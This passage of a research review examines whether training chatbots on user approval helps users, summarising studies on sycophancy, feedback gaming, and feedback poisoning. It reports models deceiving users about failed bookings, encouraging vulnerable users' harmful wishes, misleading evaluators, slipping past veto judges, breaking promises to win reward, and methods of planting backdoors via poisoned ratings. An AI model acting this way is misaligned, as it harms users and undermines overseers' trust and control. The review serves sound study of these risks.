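| 0 | | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
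| 0.1 | +9.7% (1% to 19%) | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% (19% to 37%) | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to about 1,100 at the lower weight and 1,280 at the higher one. The intervals are too narrow because they treat every prompt as independent, although one person may send many. At the lower weight, the real increase may have been close to zero.

The reported helpfulness losses of 4% and 16% are hard to interpret because only the difference between two scores is meaningful under the Bradley–Terry formula. If these are ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, gaps of 0.07 and 0.25 imply that annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 52% and 56% of the time, which is a real loss but a smaller one than "16%" suggests.

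The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. Training a model on its scores does little to favour unwelcome truths over warm falsehoods. The reward model also sometimes penalised proper refusals, because people seldom send a heart when a chatbot turns them down. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped.

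Yet the same reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with live hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. We would expect a reward model to predict approval this well while judging facts poorly if approval depends mostly on tone. None of those ten versions had trained directly on hearts, so the correlation may not hold once a chatbot learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

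Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, so approval does contain information about quality. The lower helpfulness scores could reflect a difference in taste between users and annotators, but that explanation is less convincing for the goodbyes. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and the reward model favoured a response that said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart.

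The experiment did not measure whether people were better off after talking to the chatbot. To find that out, researchers have to study how people are doing as well as how they react to the chatbot.

### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On open-ended requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions far more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge personal disputes. The community had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

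Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from such a post and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real past conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. One version of the model took their side and the other did not. The agreeable version endorsed people about as often as commercial models do.

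In the live conversations, people who used the agreeable model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was half a point lower. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at up to two points for being in the right and nearly one and a half points for willingness to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

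Participants still rated the quality of the agreeable answers 9% to 15% higher, trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Many described it as objective or fair. Each person had used only one version, as in an A/B test, so a company that ran the same comparison would probably have released the sycophantic model.

Two obvious remedies, a more machine-like tone and telling people that a reply came from an AI, did not weaken the effect on people's judgments. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, participants told that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those told it came from a person, but they moved just as far towards thinking they were right.

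An important limitation of the live experiment is that nobody knew who had been at fault in the participants' real conflicts, so some of those who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes avoid this problem if one accepts the Reddit community's verdict. All three experiments also compared agreement with criticism, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from each. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval.

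### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included the neutral comparison and followed people for longer. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 participants to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI that offered several perspectives, an AI that challenged them, or no AI. Participants with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

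By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. Their satisfaction with their real social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with others. The researchers' analysis suggests that friends may have become less satisfying by comparison with the AI. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13.

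Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the sycophantic AI brought the wider benefits that often come from feeling understood by someone close. It did not make people feel better understood by others or more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Yet they repeatedly rated it as more helpful than the other AIs and felt better for having talked to it. A company that collected these ratings throughout the three weeks would have seen only signs that the product was better.

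In a separate experiment, 500 people talked to all three AIs without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with 33% in an even split. Their main reasons were that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. People who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to mention objective advice. A majority vote would therefore favour the sycophantic AI, even though nearly half the participants preferred one of the others.

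These results call for some caution about Cheng and colleagues' findings. Ibrahim and colleagues ran another experiment, with 1,099 people. Those who had one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not blame the other party more, or consider that party's perspective less, than those who talked to a neutral AI. The two studies used different measures, so their results do not contradict each other. But criticism may have caused part of the difference in the *Science* experiments. The three-week effect on social satisfaction was also small, and the researchers had classed that measure as exploratory in advance.

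Not everyone wants AI models to stop validating them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions about ChatGPT and found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9% of them. Other people defended it, including one who compared it to an established therapeutic technique. Reassurance can be good for someone who is needlessly hard on themselves. But someone who needs to apologise is also pleased to be reassured, so approval doesn't show whether the reassurance was good for the user.

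### Votes in real conversations

Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues recruited participants and told the models how to behave. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to study 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. They looked for signs that a chat could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They call this risk disempowerment potential. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

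In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some people also sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and later regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". When users give a draft a thumbs-up, they don't yet know how sending it will turn out.

This evidence comes from real votes, but it can't establish cause. People who rate responses may not be typical users, and the tool usually detects a risk of harm rather than actual harm. Subject matter could also explain part of the pattern, because Nie and colleagues found that ratings vary with the type of conversation, and most of the disempowerment potential was in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else, in which case the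 votes would accurately reflect what they want.

Anthropic has similarly found that sycophancy is more concentrated in some topics. According to figures Willison quoted in May 2026, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Someone asking whether their partner is being unfair usually can't check the answer and may badly want to hear a particular answer.

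People seem to express approval most readily where it is least reliable. Han and colleagues found that heart reactions clustered in emotional conversations, personal writing and recommendations. If a company trained on all its approval data, those conversations would have a disproportionate influence on the model. The company could instead leave out personal advice and train only on approval of work that users can test.

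### Would longer-term signals do better?

In its first account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI blamed a focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Approval might be a better guide to what is good for users if companies measured it later. Flattery that pleases someone today may annoy them by next month, and the consequences of bad advice take time to appear.

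How well approval tracks users' interests depends a lot on how the company measures satisfaction. Return visits are the easiest measure to collect, and they should fall if a chatbot is slow or often wrong. But users were more likely to return to HH daily, as well as preferring it in the moment, so giving more weight to return visits would have made OpenAI more likely to release it. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants also intended to return more often to the model that had made them less willing to repair a relationship.

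Two users might each quarrel with a sister. One assistant suggests a phone call, the siblings make up, and the user stops bringing up the quarrel after three visits. The other assistant agrees that the sister is selfish, the quarrel drags on, and the user comes back 20 times. The second assistant scores much higher if success is measured by return visits. The same problem arises whenever a good answer means the user no longer needs to ask.

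OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use harmed them, since loneliness might lead people to use a chatbot more. But a company cannot assume that its most frequent users benefit most.

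In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o the following month. At the time, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose the model every day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people and reported that users were protesting, partly because they found its successor cold. Their loyalty could come from help that the newer model did not provide or from dependence on a flattering companion, and data on how often they return would look the same in both cases.

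A company could get better feedback by waiting a month and then asking users whether a piece of advice had turned out well. Someone whose spreadsheet formula failed or whose business plan collapsed could say so, and the answer would reflect what happened as well as how the advice sounded. This would work well for many practical questions.

Asking users later how advice turned out would work less well for personal questions. A person who never apologised can't know how the apology would have gone. The advice may also have changed the standard by which they judge it, as with Bob, an example from Carroll and colleagues, who ends up glad to have become a conspiracy theorist. Those who stopped using the product might not answer. The longer the company waits, the harder it is to tell which of a person's many conversations affected the outcome. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals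 such as retention can be much harder to model than heart reactions, although they also suggest training on retention and trust in future.

Long-term measures are therefore more practical for comparing whole models than for rewarding single answers. For a common type of test, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. This number gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Ibrahim and colleagues' effect on social satisfaction had a $d$ of 0.20, which requires about 400 people per group. An effect a quarter as large would require 6,400, still a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. But suppose the original effect came equally from 300 answers. Each answer would account for a $d$ of less than 0.001, and detecting the effect of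 changing just one would take about 36 million people per group. A reward model can pool similar answers, which helps, but the signal in each would remain very faint.

### The trial that would decide

A convincing trial would train models on real people's feedback and then follow other people who use them. Studies so far have each done only part of this. Han and colleagues trained a model on users' approval but did not follow the users afterward. Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues studied people, but they told their models to be agreeable instead of having them learn it from votes. Experiments in which models learn manipulation from feedback have so far used simulated users.

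A study could train four copies of one model on the same prompts for the same amount of time. The first would learn from annotators' ratings, the second from users' immediate votes, the third from users' votes a month later, and the fourth from whether users returned. Researchers would then freeze the weights, randomly assign consenting adults to one copy each and follow them for at least six months. They would need to include people who stopped using their assistant, since an honest model might drive away some users and its results would look better if only the remaining users were counted.

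The outcomes should not depend on how much people like the assistant. Researchers could ask both parties to a quarrel whether they had resolved it. Months after code was written, programmers could check it for defects without knowing which model wrote it. For questions about health or money, a short test could show whether people's beliefs had become more accurate. Standard questionnaires could track loneliness. Researchers would also include participants' own ratings in the results, to find out whether ratings and outcomes agree.

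If people rated the vote-trained model higher and did at least as well with it as others did with the annotator-trained model, approval would be a reasonable guide to what is good for them. If they rated it higher but did worse, the critics would be right. Better results from the model trained on delayed votes would support OpenAI's promise to look further ahead. The answer could easily vary by subject, with votes improving code but making personal advice worse.

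Averages might also hide harm to a minority. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that those most at risk from constant validation include people prone to delusional thinking, who studies suggest could make up 5% to 15% of the population. If the share were 5%, a group of 6,400 participants would include only 320 such people, enough to detect a $d$ of about 0.22 but nothing much smaller. To detect an effect of 0.1 among them, the trial would need about 32,000 people per group. It would also need rules for stopping early if some participants were getting worse. OpenAI or Meta could recruit that many people from its existing users, but outside researchers would need a company's cooperation to reach them and to get the votes for training the models.

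## Does training on user feedback teach models to manipulate?

Williams and colleagues carried out the training half of such a trial, with language models standing in for the users. In all four settings they tried, a model trained on the simulated users' ratings learned feedback gaming, which means winning good ratings by influencing or deceiving the person who gives them. But they had designed the simulated users to reward gaming with good ratings, so the result is better evidence of what training does with such ratings than of how often real people give them.

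### The training loop

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The current model replies to simulated users, each with a different problem.
2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. Software treats the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and drops the rest.
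4. KTO, the method for learning from single votes, adjusts the weights, and the new model starts again at step 1.

The researchers continued training until ratings stopped rising, then kept the version with the highest ratings, as a company probably would. They had generated about 128,000 opening situations, so the model never saw the same one twice and couldn't memorise which answer to give.

| Setting | What simulated users rated highly | What the model learned |
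|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as to gamble or steal | To encourage the wish |
| Booking | Apparent success, because they could not see errors | To lie about the booking or steer the user away from it |
| Advice on actions | Conversations after a risky action that they had enjoyed | To play down the risks and encourage the action |
| Politics | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

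In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets considers taking medication from work and selling it to buy more tickets. The trained model calls the plan clever, compares it to a temporary loan and tells her how to avoid being noticed.

In the booking setting, the tool always failed. Some replies claimed it had worked, and others kept asking for travel details as if nothing had happened. Still others asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather, and a user who gave up on the trip would never find out about the error.

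The advice setting comes closest to the theory of feedback tampering, because the model's advice changes how the user feels when rating later replies. It is also the least realistic, because users who took up smoking or gambling always had a good time at first. Williams and colleagues accept that this is artificial.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers because KTO can only reinforce replies that the model already writes, and the original model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. Small differences probably add up over the rounds. A reply that discourages gambling a little less firmly gets a slightly better rating, so the next version is less firm on average, and some of its replies are even less firm than that.

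Conversations in the main experiments lasted one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and produced no more harm than the short conversations. The experiments therefore don't test the theoretical prediction that manipulation gets worse when a system can plan further ahead.

### Two users in a hundred

Most people would not reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging them to steal, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Some users, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. The others rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat everyone else properly.

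Some invented figures show why this pays. Suppose 98% of users approve of honest replies at a rate of 0.80. The other 2% approve of honest replies at 0.30 and of harmful ones at 0.90. If the model is honest with everyone, its average approval is

$$0.98 \times 0.80 + 0.02 \times 0.30 = 0.790.$$

If it gives harmful replies only to the vulnerable users, the average becomes

$$0.98 \times 0.80 + 0.02 \times 0.90 = 0.802.$$

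Overall approval rises by only 0.012, but among vulnerable users it rises by 0.60. If the model can recognise these users, it can change its replies to them without losing any approval from the rest. An A/B test would need roughly 18,000 rated replies per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and if it did, the company would conclude that the new model was better.

Recognition has to be accurate, though. Suppose ordinary users approve of harmful replies at a rate of only 0.20, and the model mistakes a fraction $f$ of them for vulnerable ones. Average approval is then

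$$0.802 - 0.98\,f\,(0.80 - 0.20) = 0.802 - 0.588f,$$

which falls below the honest model's 0.790 once $f$ exceeds about 2%. The model can afford to misjudge only about one ordinary user in 49.

Follow-up experiments, in which half the users were vulnerable, tested how obvious the signs of vulnerability had to be for the model to target those users. The model did not need to be told that anyone was gullible. In one version the groups differed only in whether they liked red or blue, and the model learned to target the users who liked red even faster than it had learned to target gullible ones. When the signs were faint, it had difficulty telling the groups apart after one message but could do so after two turns. When both groups opened with identical messages, it gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

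If half the users are vulnerable, a model that targets them with a 20% error rate can still gain approval overall. If only 2% are vulnerable, the errors would lose almost ten times as much approval as the targeting gained, using the invented figures above. Targeting a very small group therefore probably depends on clear clues, such as the profiles in the main experiment or a product's memory of its users.

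### How the models justified it

The researchers asked a model trained this way to write out its reasoning before replying, to see how it would explain itself. Vulnerable users had made up 10% of its training population. The researchers showed the model two versions of a fictional man who was three days off methamphetamine and afraid of losing his job, changing only his character traits.

When the profile described him as heavily dependent on the chatbot, the model reasoned that a small dose would help him keep his job and that it should validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". When the profile described him as willing to consider the effect on his family, the model reasoned that he should stay clean.

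The model's reasoning almost always justified its advice as good for the user, even when the advice was dangerous. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, the term for when people find arguments for what they already want to do. They had to use an extreme prompt to get detailed explanations, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. So these passages are poor evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone. They do suggest that a reviewer looking for an openly stated plan to exploit users would usually find a sincere-sounding excuse instead.

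### Safety data and vetoes

Williams and colleagues tested two ways to prevent manipulation while keeping the benefits of user feedback. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training, but this did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. A model that can recognise vulnerable users can probably learn to behave safely in the safety examples and still manipulate those users, because the examples rarely resemble conversations with them.

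The researchers' second remedy was a veto, in which another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

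In the booking task, the veto stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge let this subtler steering through even though the researchers had given it every advantage they could think of, including access to the error messages and an explicit warning that hiding them from the user was deception.

Vetoes failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy and politics, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In booking and advice, the judge often failed to flag harmful conversations. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger one would presumably miss less. But training would still favour responses that pleased users and got past the judge.

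### Why standard tests missed the change

The researchers also gave the trained models three published tests. The first measures whether a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether its comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution are kinder when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. The third measures how toxic the model's completions of 400 incomplete sentences are.

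Test scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on users who rewarded gaming. The therapy model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as before training. None of the tests involves someone who wants permission to gamble, so none prompts such a model to behave differently.

The harmful behaviour, however, spread beyond the training prompts. The model trained to give advice on risky actions also lied about bookings, a task it had not been trained on. The safety examples improved the test scores but did not stop the harm in therapy conversations, so a company relying on those scores would have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked.

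Other tests can pick up some kinds of gaming. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models to act as shopping assistants, using ratings from simulated customers. After training, the models did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The assistants had learned to mislead customers in general, and a general test is more likely to catch that than behaviour that only certain users see.

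### Would real people reward this?

The most obvious objection to Williams and colleagues' results is that they wrote the instructions for the simulated users. If a simulated user is told to like encouragement to steal, it isn't surprising that training produces a model that encourages theft. They reply that the experiment requires only a small minority of real users to behave this way. That assumption is reasonable for therapy conversations, but it leaves open how large the minority is and how often its members rate responses.

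The booking result needs no such minority, because nobody can mark down an error they cannot see. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment makes the same point with more ordinary customers. The assistant could see the features of three products, such as a television's resolution, while customers had to ask. They chose a product, or none, and rated the conversation. The researchers separately measured how well each customer had actually done:

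- A customer who bought nothing scored 0.
- A customer whose purchase lacked the feature they needed scored −1.
- Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

As training went on, satisfaction rose but the true score fell below zero, so customers would have done better on average by buying nothing. In one conversation, the assistant said that two of three televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when none of them did.

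Liang and colleagues then showed the simulated customer the likely outcome of the purchase before it rated the conversation. Satisfaction and the true score then rose together. In a separate study, human participants did better with the assistant trained with hindsight and were more satisfied. These results support asking people later how practical advice turned out.

The best evidence on personal advice comes from Sharma and colleagues' study of real user votes on Claude conversations. Approval of potentially harmful conversations was above the baseline in every subject area, so differences in topic are unlikely to be the whole explanation. People seem to reward being misled as long as they don't notice. Approval was also above the baseline when users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief, but far below it when they showed signs of regret after acting on Claude's words or accepting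 its moral judgments.

But a company can weaken this effect before it reaches the model. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They gave it up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts and selected the one it scored highest. This neither raised nor lowered the share of potentially harmful answers by much, although the raw votes would suggest a strong preference for them.

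### Misleading people who are trying to be accurate

Simulated users may also be easier to fool than people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with 45 human evaluators and paid them more for correct judgments. Thirty-five of them, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a question about a long passage was correct. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

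The evaluators judged answers from small models before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. Training used three different rewards. The first was a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, where people write their own prompts and choose between two answers, so it was close to user feedback. The second imitated earlier evaluators' judgments. The third, for programming, rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, much as a hurried person might check only those, because the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model.

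| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, earlier evaluators | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more accurate after training, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The models had become better at making wrong answers look right. In reading tasks, they invented statistics or selected quotations that supported the wrong choice. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote.

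Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after training, depending on the task and reward, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. Evaluators also spent at least as much time on the trained model's answers as on the original's. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. The likely cause was therefore the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

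This study provides stronger evidence than any simulation does that training on approval can teach a model to deceive real people. It covers only factual questions and code. The evaluators had little time, but so do most people who click thumbs-up. The study can't show whether models learn to target particular people, because the models knew nothing about the evaluators.

### Do larger and newer models behave the same way?

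Williams and colleagues repeated their main experiment on Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. Problematic behaviour increased substantially in these too, although the researchers had spent less time tuning the training. Larger size alone did not prevent the behaviour, but even the largest model is small compared with the systems companies now sell.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran a similar experiment in competitive settings, where models learned to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models gained sales, votes and engagement, but also produced more deception and disinformation. This supports the general finding with different tasks, though the audiences were again simulated.

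Current models can recognise and exploit a vulnerable person when given a reason to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as a company's customer-service assistant. In one scenario, a customer who says money is very tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. Without further instructions, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When hidden instructions told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and cited the customer's tight finances as the reason.

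Fourteen of the 15 models promoted whatever the company wanted, and 12 used customers' distress or money problems to do so. Across nine open models, this exploitation was 10.4 percentage points more common when customers said money was tight than when they said it was not an issue, and 6.7 points more common when they were anxious than when they were calm. The remaining model, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the company's choice in at most 2.1% of replies. So newer models can be trained to resist such instructions, at least in this test.

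The experiment shows that many of these models can already exploit a vulnerable customer, so training would only have to reward them for it. It doesn't show that user feedback would do that, because the models were following instructions. But users might not give manipulative models lower ratings. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds that people chose a worse option by five to eight. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

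The best evidence about reinforcement learning in a large commercial model comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single training run that focused on ability and included no safety training. They tested whether the model did what its users and developers wanted or what it believed its grader, the automated process that scored its answers, would reward. Because the two usually coincide, they trained copies of each version on invented documents that made the two conflict.

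In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other set reverses the two. The researchers then gave the model a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed that tool to finish.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
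|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 programming tests of harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, later versions also sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or the law. When the documents described a disagreement between users and OpenAI's leaders, with no grader involved, the model's choices changed much less over the run.

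This experiment used a software grader, not user feedback. If user votes were the reward, a model with the same tendency would presumably try to win votes even when it believed a different answer would serve the user better. That inference rests on one training run with mostly short coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues warn that the tendency can vary with the type of task. But the experiment weakens the objection that only small models game feedback, because in this run more training made a much stronger model more responsive to what it thought would earn reward.

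### Products that already learn from their users

Recommender systems have trained on clicks and viewing time for years. Williams and colleagues cite two studies, Carroll and colleagues (2022) and Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), as evidence that such systems learn to influence people. In the second, a program recommending political content learned to polarise its users early on, because polarised users were easier to satisfy later. Both studies used simulated users, as did Krueger and colleagues' news service. These experiments show that algorithms can learn to influence users when that strategy is available, but not how much real recommenders have changed people's politics.

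Chatbots trained on engagement provide more direct, but anecdotal, evidence of the risk. In 2023, journalists reported on a man whose chatbot had encouraged his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II and on another who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Williams and colleagues note that these cases occurred on some of the only platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback, and think such training could explain the chatbots' behaviour. Two cases can't establish that, especially since companion apps may attract more people in distress and any chatbot can behave badly in a long conversation.

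Meta's experience with its AI characters is better documented and less dramatic. Nie and colleagues found that models trained to predict users' reactions gave too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed, and too little to the quality of the latest reply. If a company used these predictions as a reward over a whole conversation, a chatbot could increase its reward by putting the user in a good mood early on. After an experiment with one version of its model failed, Meta did not adopt this approach.

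The known results of companies training on real votes are milder than those in the simulations. Han and colleagues' chatbot became more cheerful and said goodbye too often, and the GPT-4o update flattered people. But these findings mostly describe behaviour across all users, and a model that targeted 2% of them could look normal on average. A company could check for this by testing the model before and after training on votes, using pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the user seems dependent on the chatbot. If training made the model give worse advice to the dependent user than to the other, that would be direct evidence of the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

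## Can a few hostile users change a shared model?

In feedback poisoning, users deliberately rate answers dishonestly. This differs from the experiments on feedback gaming, in which users rated answers sincerely and the model learned to exploit them. As few as a hundred dishonest ratings have changed a small model's behavior in the laboratory, but such ratings have had much more effect on which answer a model picks from a list than on what it writes.

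People attacked systems that learn from their users long before ChatGPT. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from conversations on Twitter. Within a day, users got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline and blamed a coordinated attack. Users had told Tay to repeat some of the worst messages, so it is unclear how much Tay had learned.

The attacks on Gmail's spam filter are a clearer case. Spammers tried to mislead the filter by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, described at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers had more control than a chatbot user does, because they could write the emails as well as the reports.

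### What the attacker controls

Poisoning experiments give their attackers very different powers, and a result for one kind of attacker may not hold for another.

| Attacker | Prompt | Response | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Writes it | Gets whatever the model produces | Chooses it |
| Paid annotator | Usually receives it | Usually receives it | Chooses it |
| Someone who can alter the training set | Writes it | Writes it | Chooses it |

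Other attackers publish text online instead of manipulating ratings, hoping that the text will be used in pretraining. This is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, much of it from the web.

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) assumed that an attacker could alter the training set. They planted a backdoor, a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger phrase switches on, by adding the phrase to the prompts in some comparisons and swapping the preferred and rejected responses. When the model was trained with DPO, changing 0.5% of the data, or about 212 comparisons, was enough to make its answers noticeably more harmful when the trigger appeared.

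But to get the number that low, they had to train a clean model first and use it to find the most influential comparisons. With randomly chosen comparisons, the attack needed 4% to 5% of the data. Without a trigger, it needed about 25% even when the researchers chose the comparisons carefully. An ordinary user has no access to the dataset and can't choose among other people's comparisons.

A dishonest annotator has less power, but can still influence a reward model. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped 5% of the comparisons in a safety dataset so that the longer answer was marked as better. The resulting model gave longer answers than an unpoisoned one on 73% of test prompts, and its answers were only slightly more harmful. The researchers searched the whole dataset for the best comparisons to flip, which a single annotator could not do. When they chose at random among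 suitable comparisons, the figure fell to 57%.

### Ratings from an ordinary account

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could do with only prompts and votes. The attacker can't write the model's responses, but can send requests that sometimes produce the unwanted answer, upvote that answer when it appears and downvote the alternative. This doesn't work if the model never gives the unwanted answer, because the attacker then has nothing to upvote. Training on the votes makes the answer more likely, and some of the change carries over to questions that other people ask.

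The main experiments used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on single votes. A typical training set had 2,000 rated responses, of which 200 were poisoned. The rest came from a standard research dataset and represented feedback from honest users. Hillel and colleagues tried to make the model treat an invented animal as real, repeat false financial news and write code that skips a security check when connecting to a website.

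| Aim | Picked the unwanted answer from a list | Gave it in a free-form answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 51% or 65%, up from 5% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The two figures for the animal come from two versions of the attack. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed.

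Adding honest feedback did not dilute the attack much. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still picked the false financial news 73% of the time, up 39 percentage points from a baseline of 34%. The baseline was already high because small models often guess when they answer vague questions about markets.

The questions about the animal offered two answers, so random guessing would have picked the false one half the time. A score of 51% means that the attack removed the model's preference for the true answer without making it prefer the false one. At 65%, the model leaned towards the false answer, but not strongly.

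### Picking a falsehood and writing one

The false claims mostly did not appear when the researchers asked an open question. They tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples with 10%, 30% or 40% of them poisoned, and in the combinations they ran, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary test they poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples. No attacker could expect to supply half of all the feedback on a popular chatbot, and the falsehood still appeared in only 16% of free-form answers.

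A poisoned model can pick a false claim in a test but rarely write it when answering an open question, as some invented figures show. Suppose that, when someone asks about the animal, the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a particular true sentence and a 1 in 100,000 chance of writing a particular false one. Poisoning makes the false sentence 200 times more likely, raising its chance to 1 in 500. If a test offers only these two sentences, the model now picks the false one. If someone asks an open question, the model can write many other things, so the false sentence appears only once in 500 answers.

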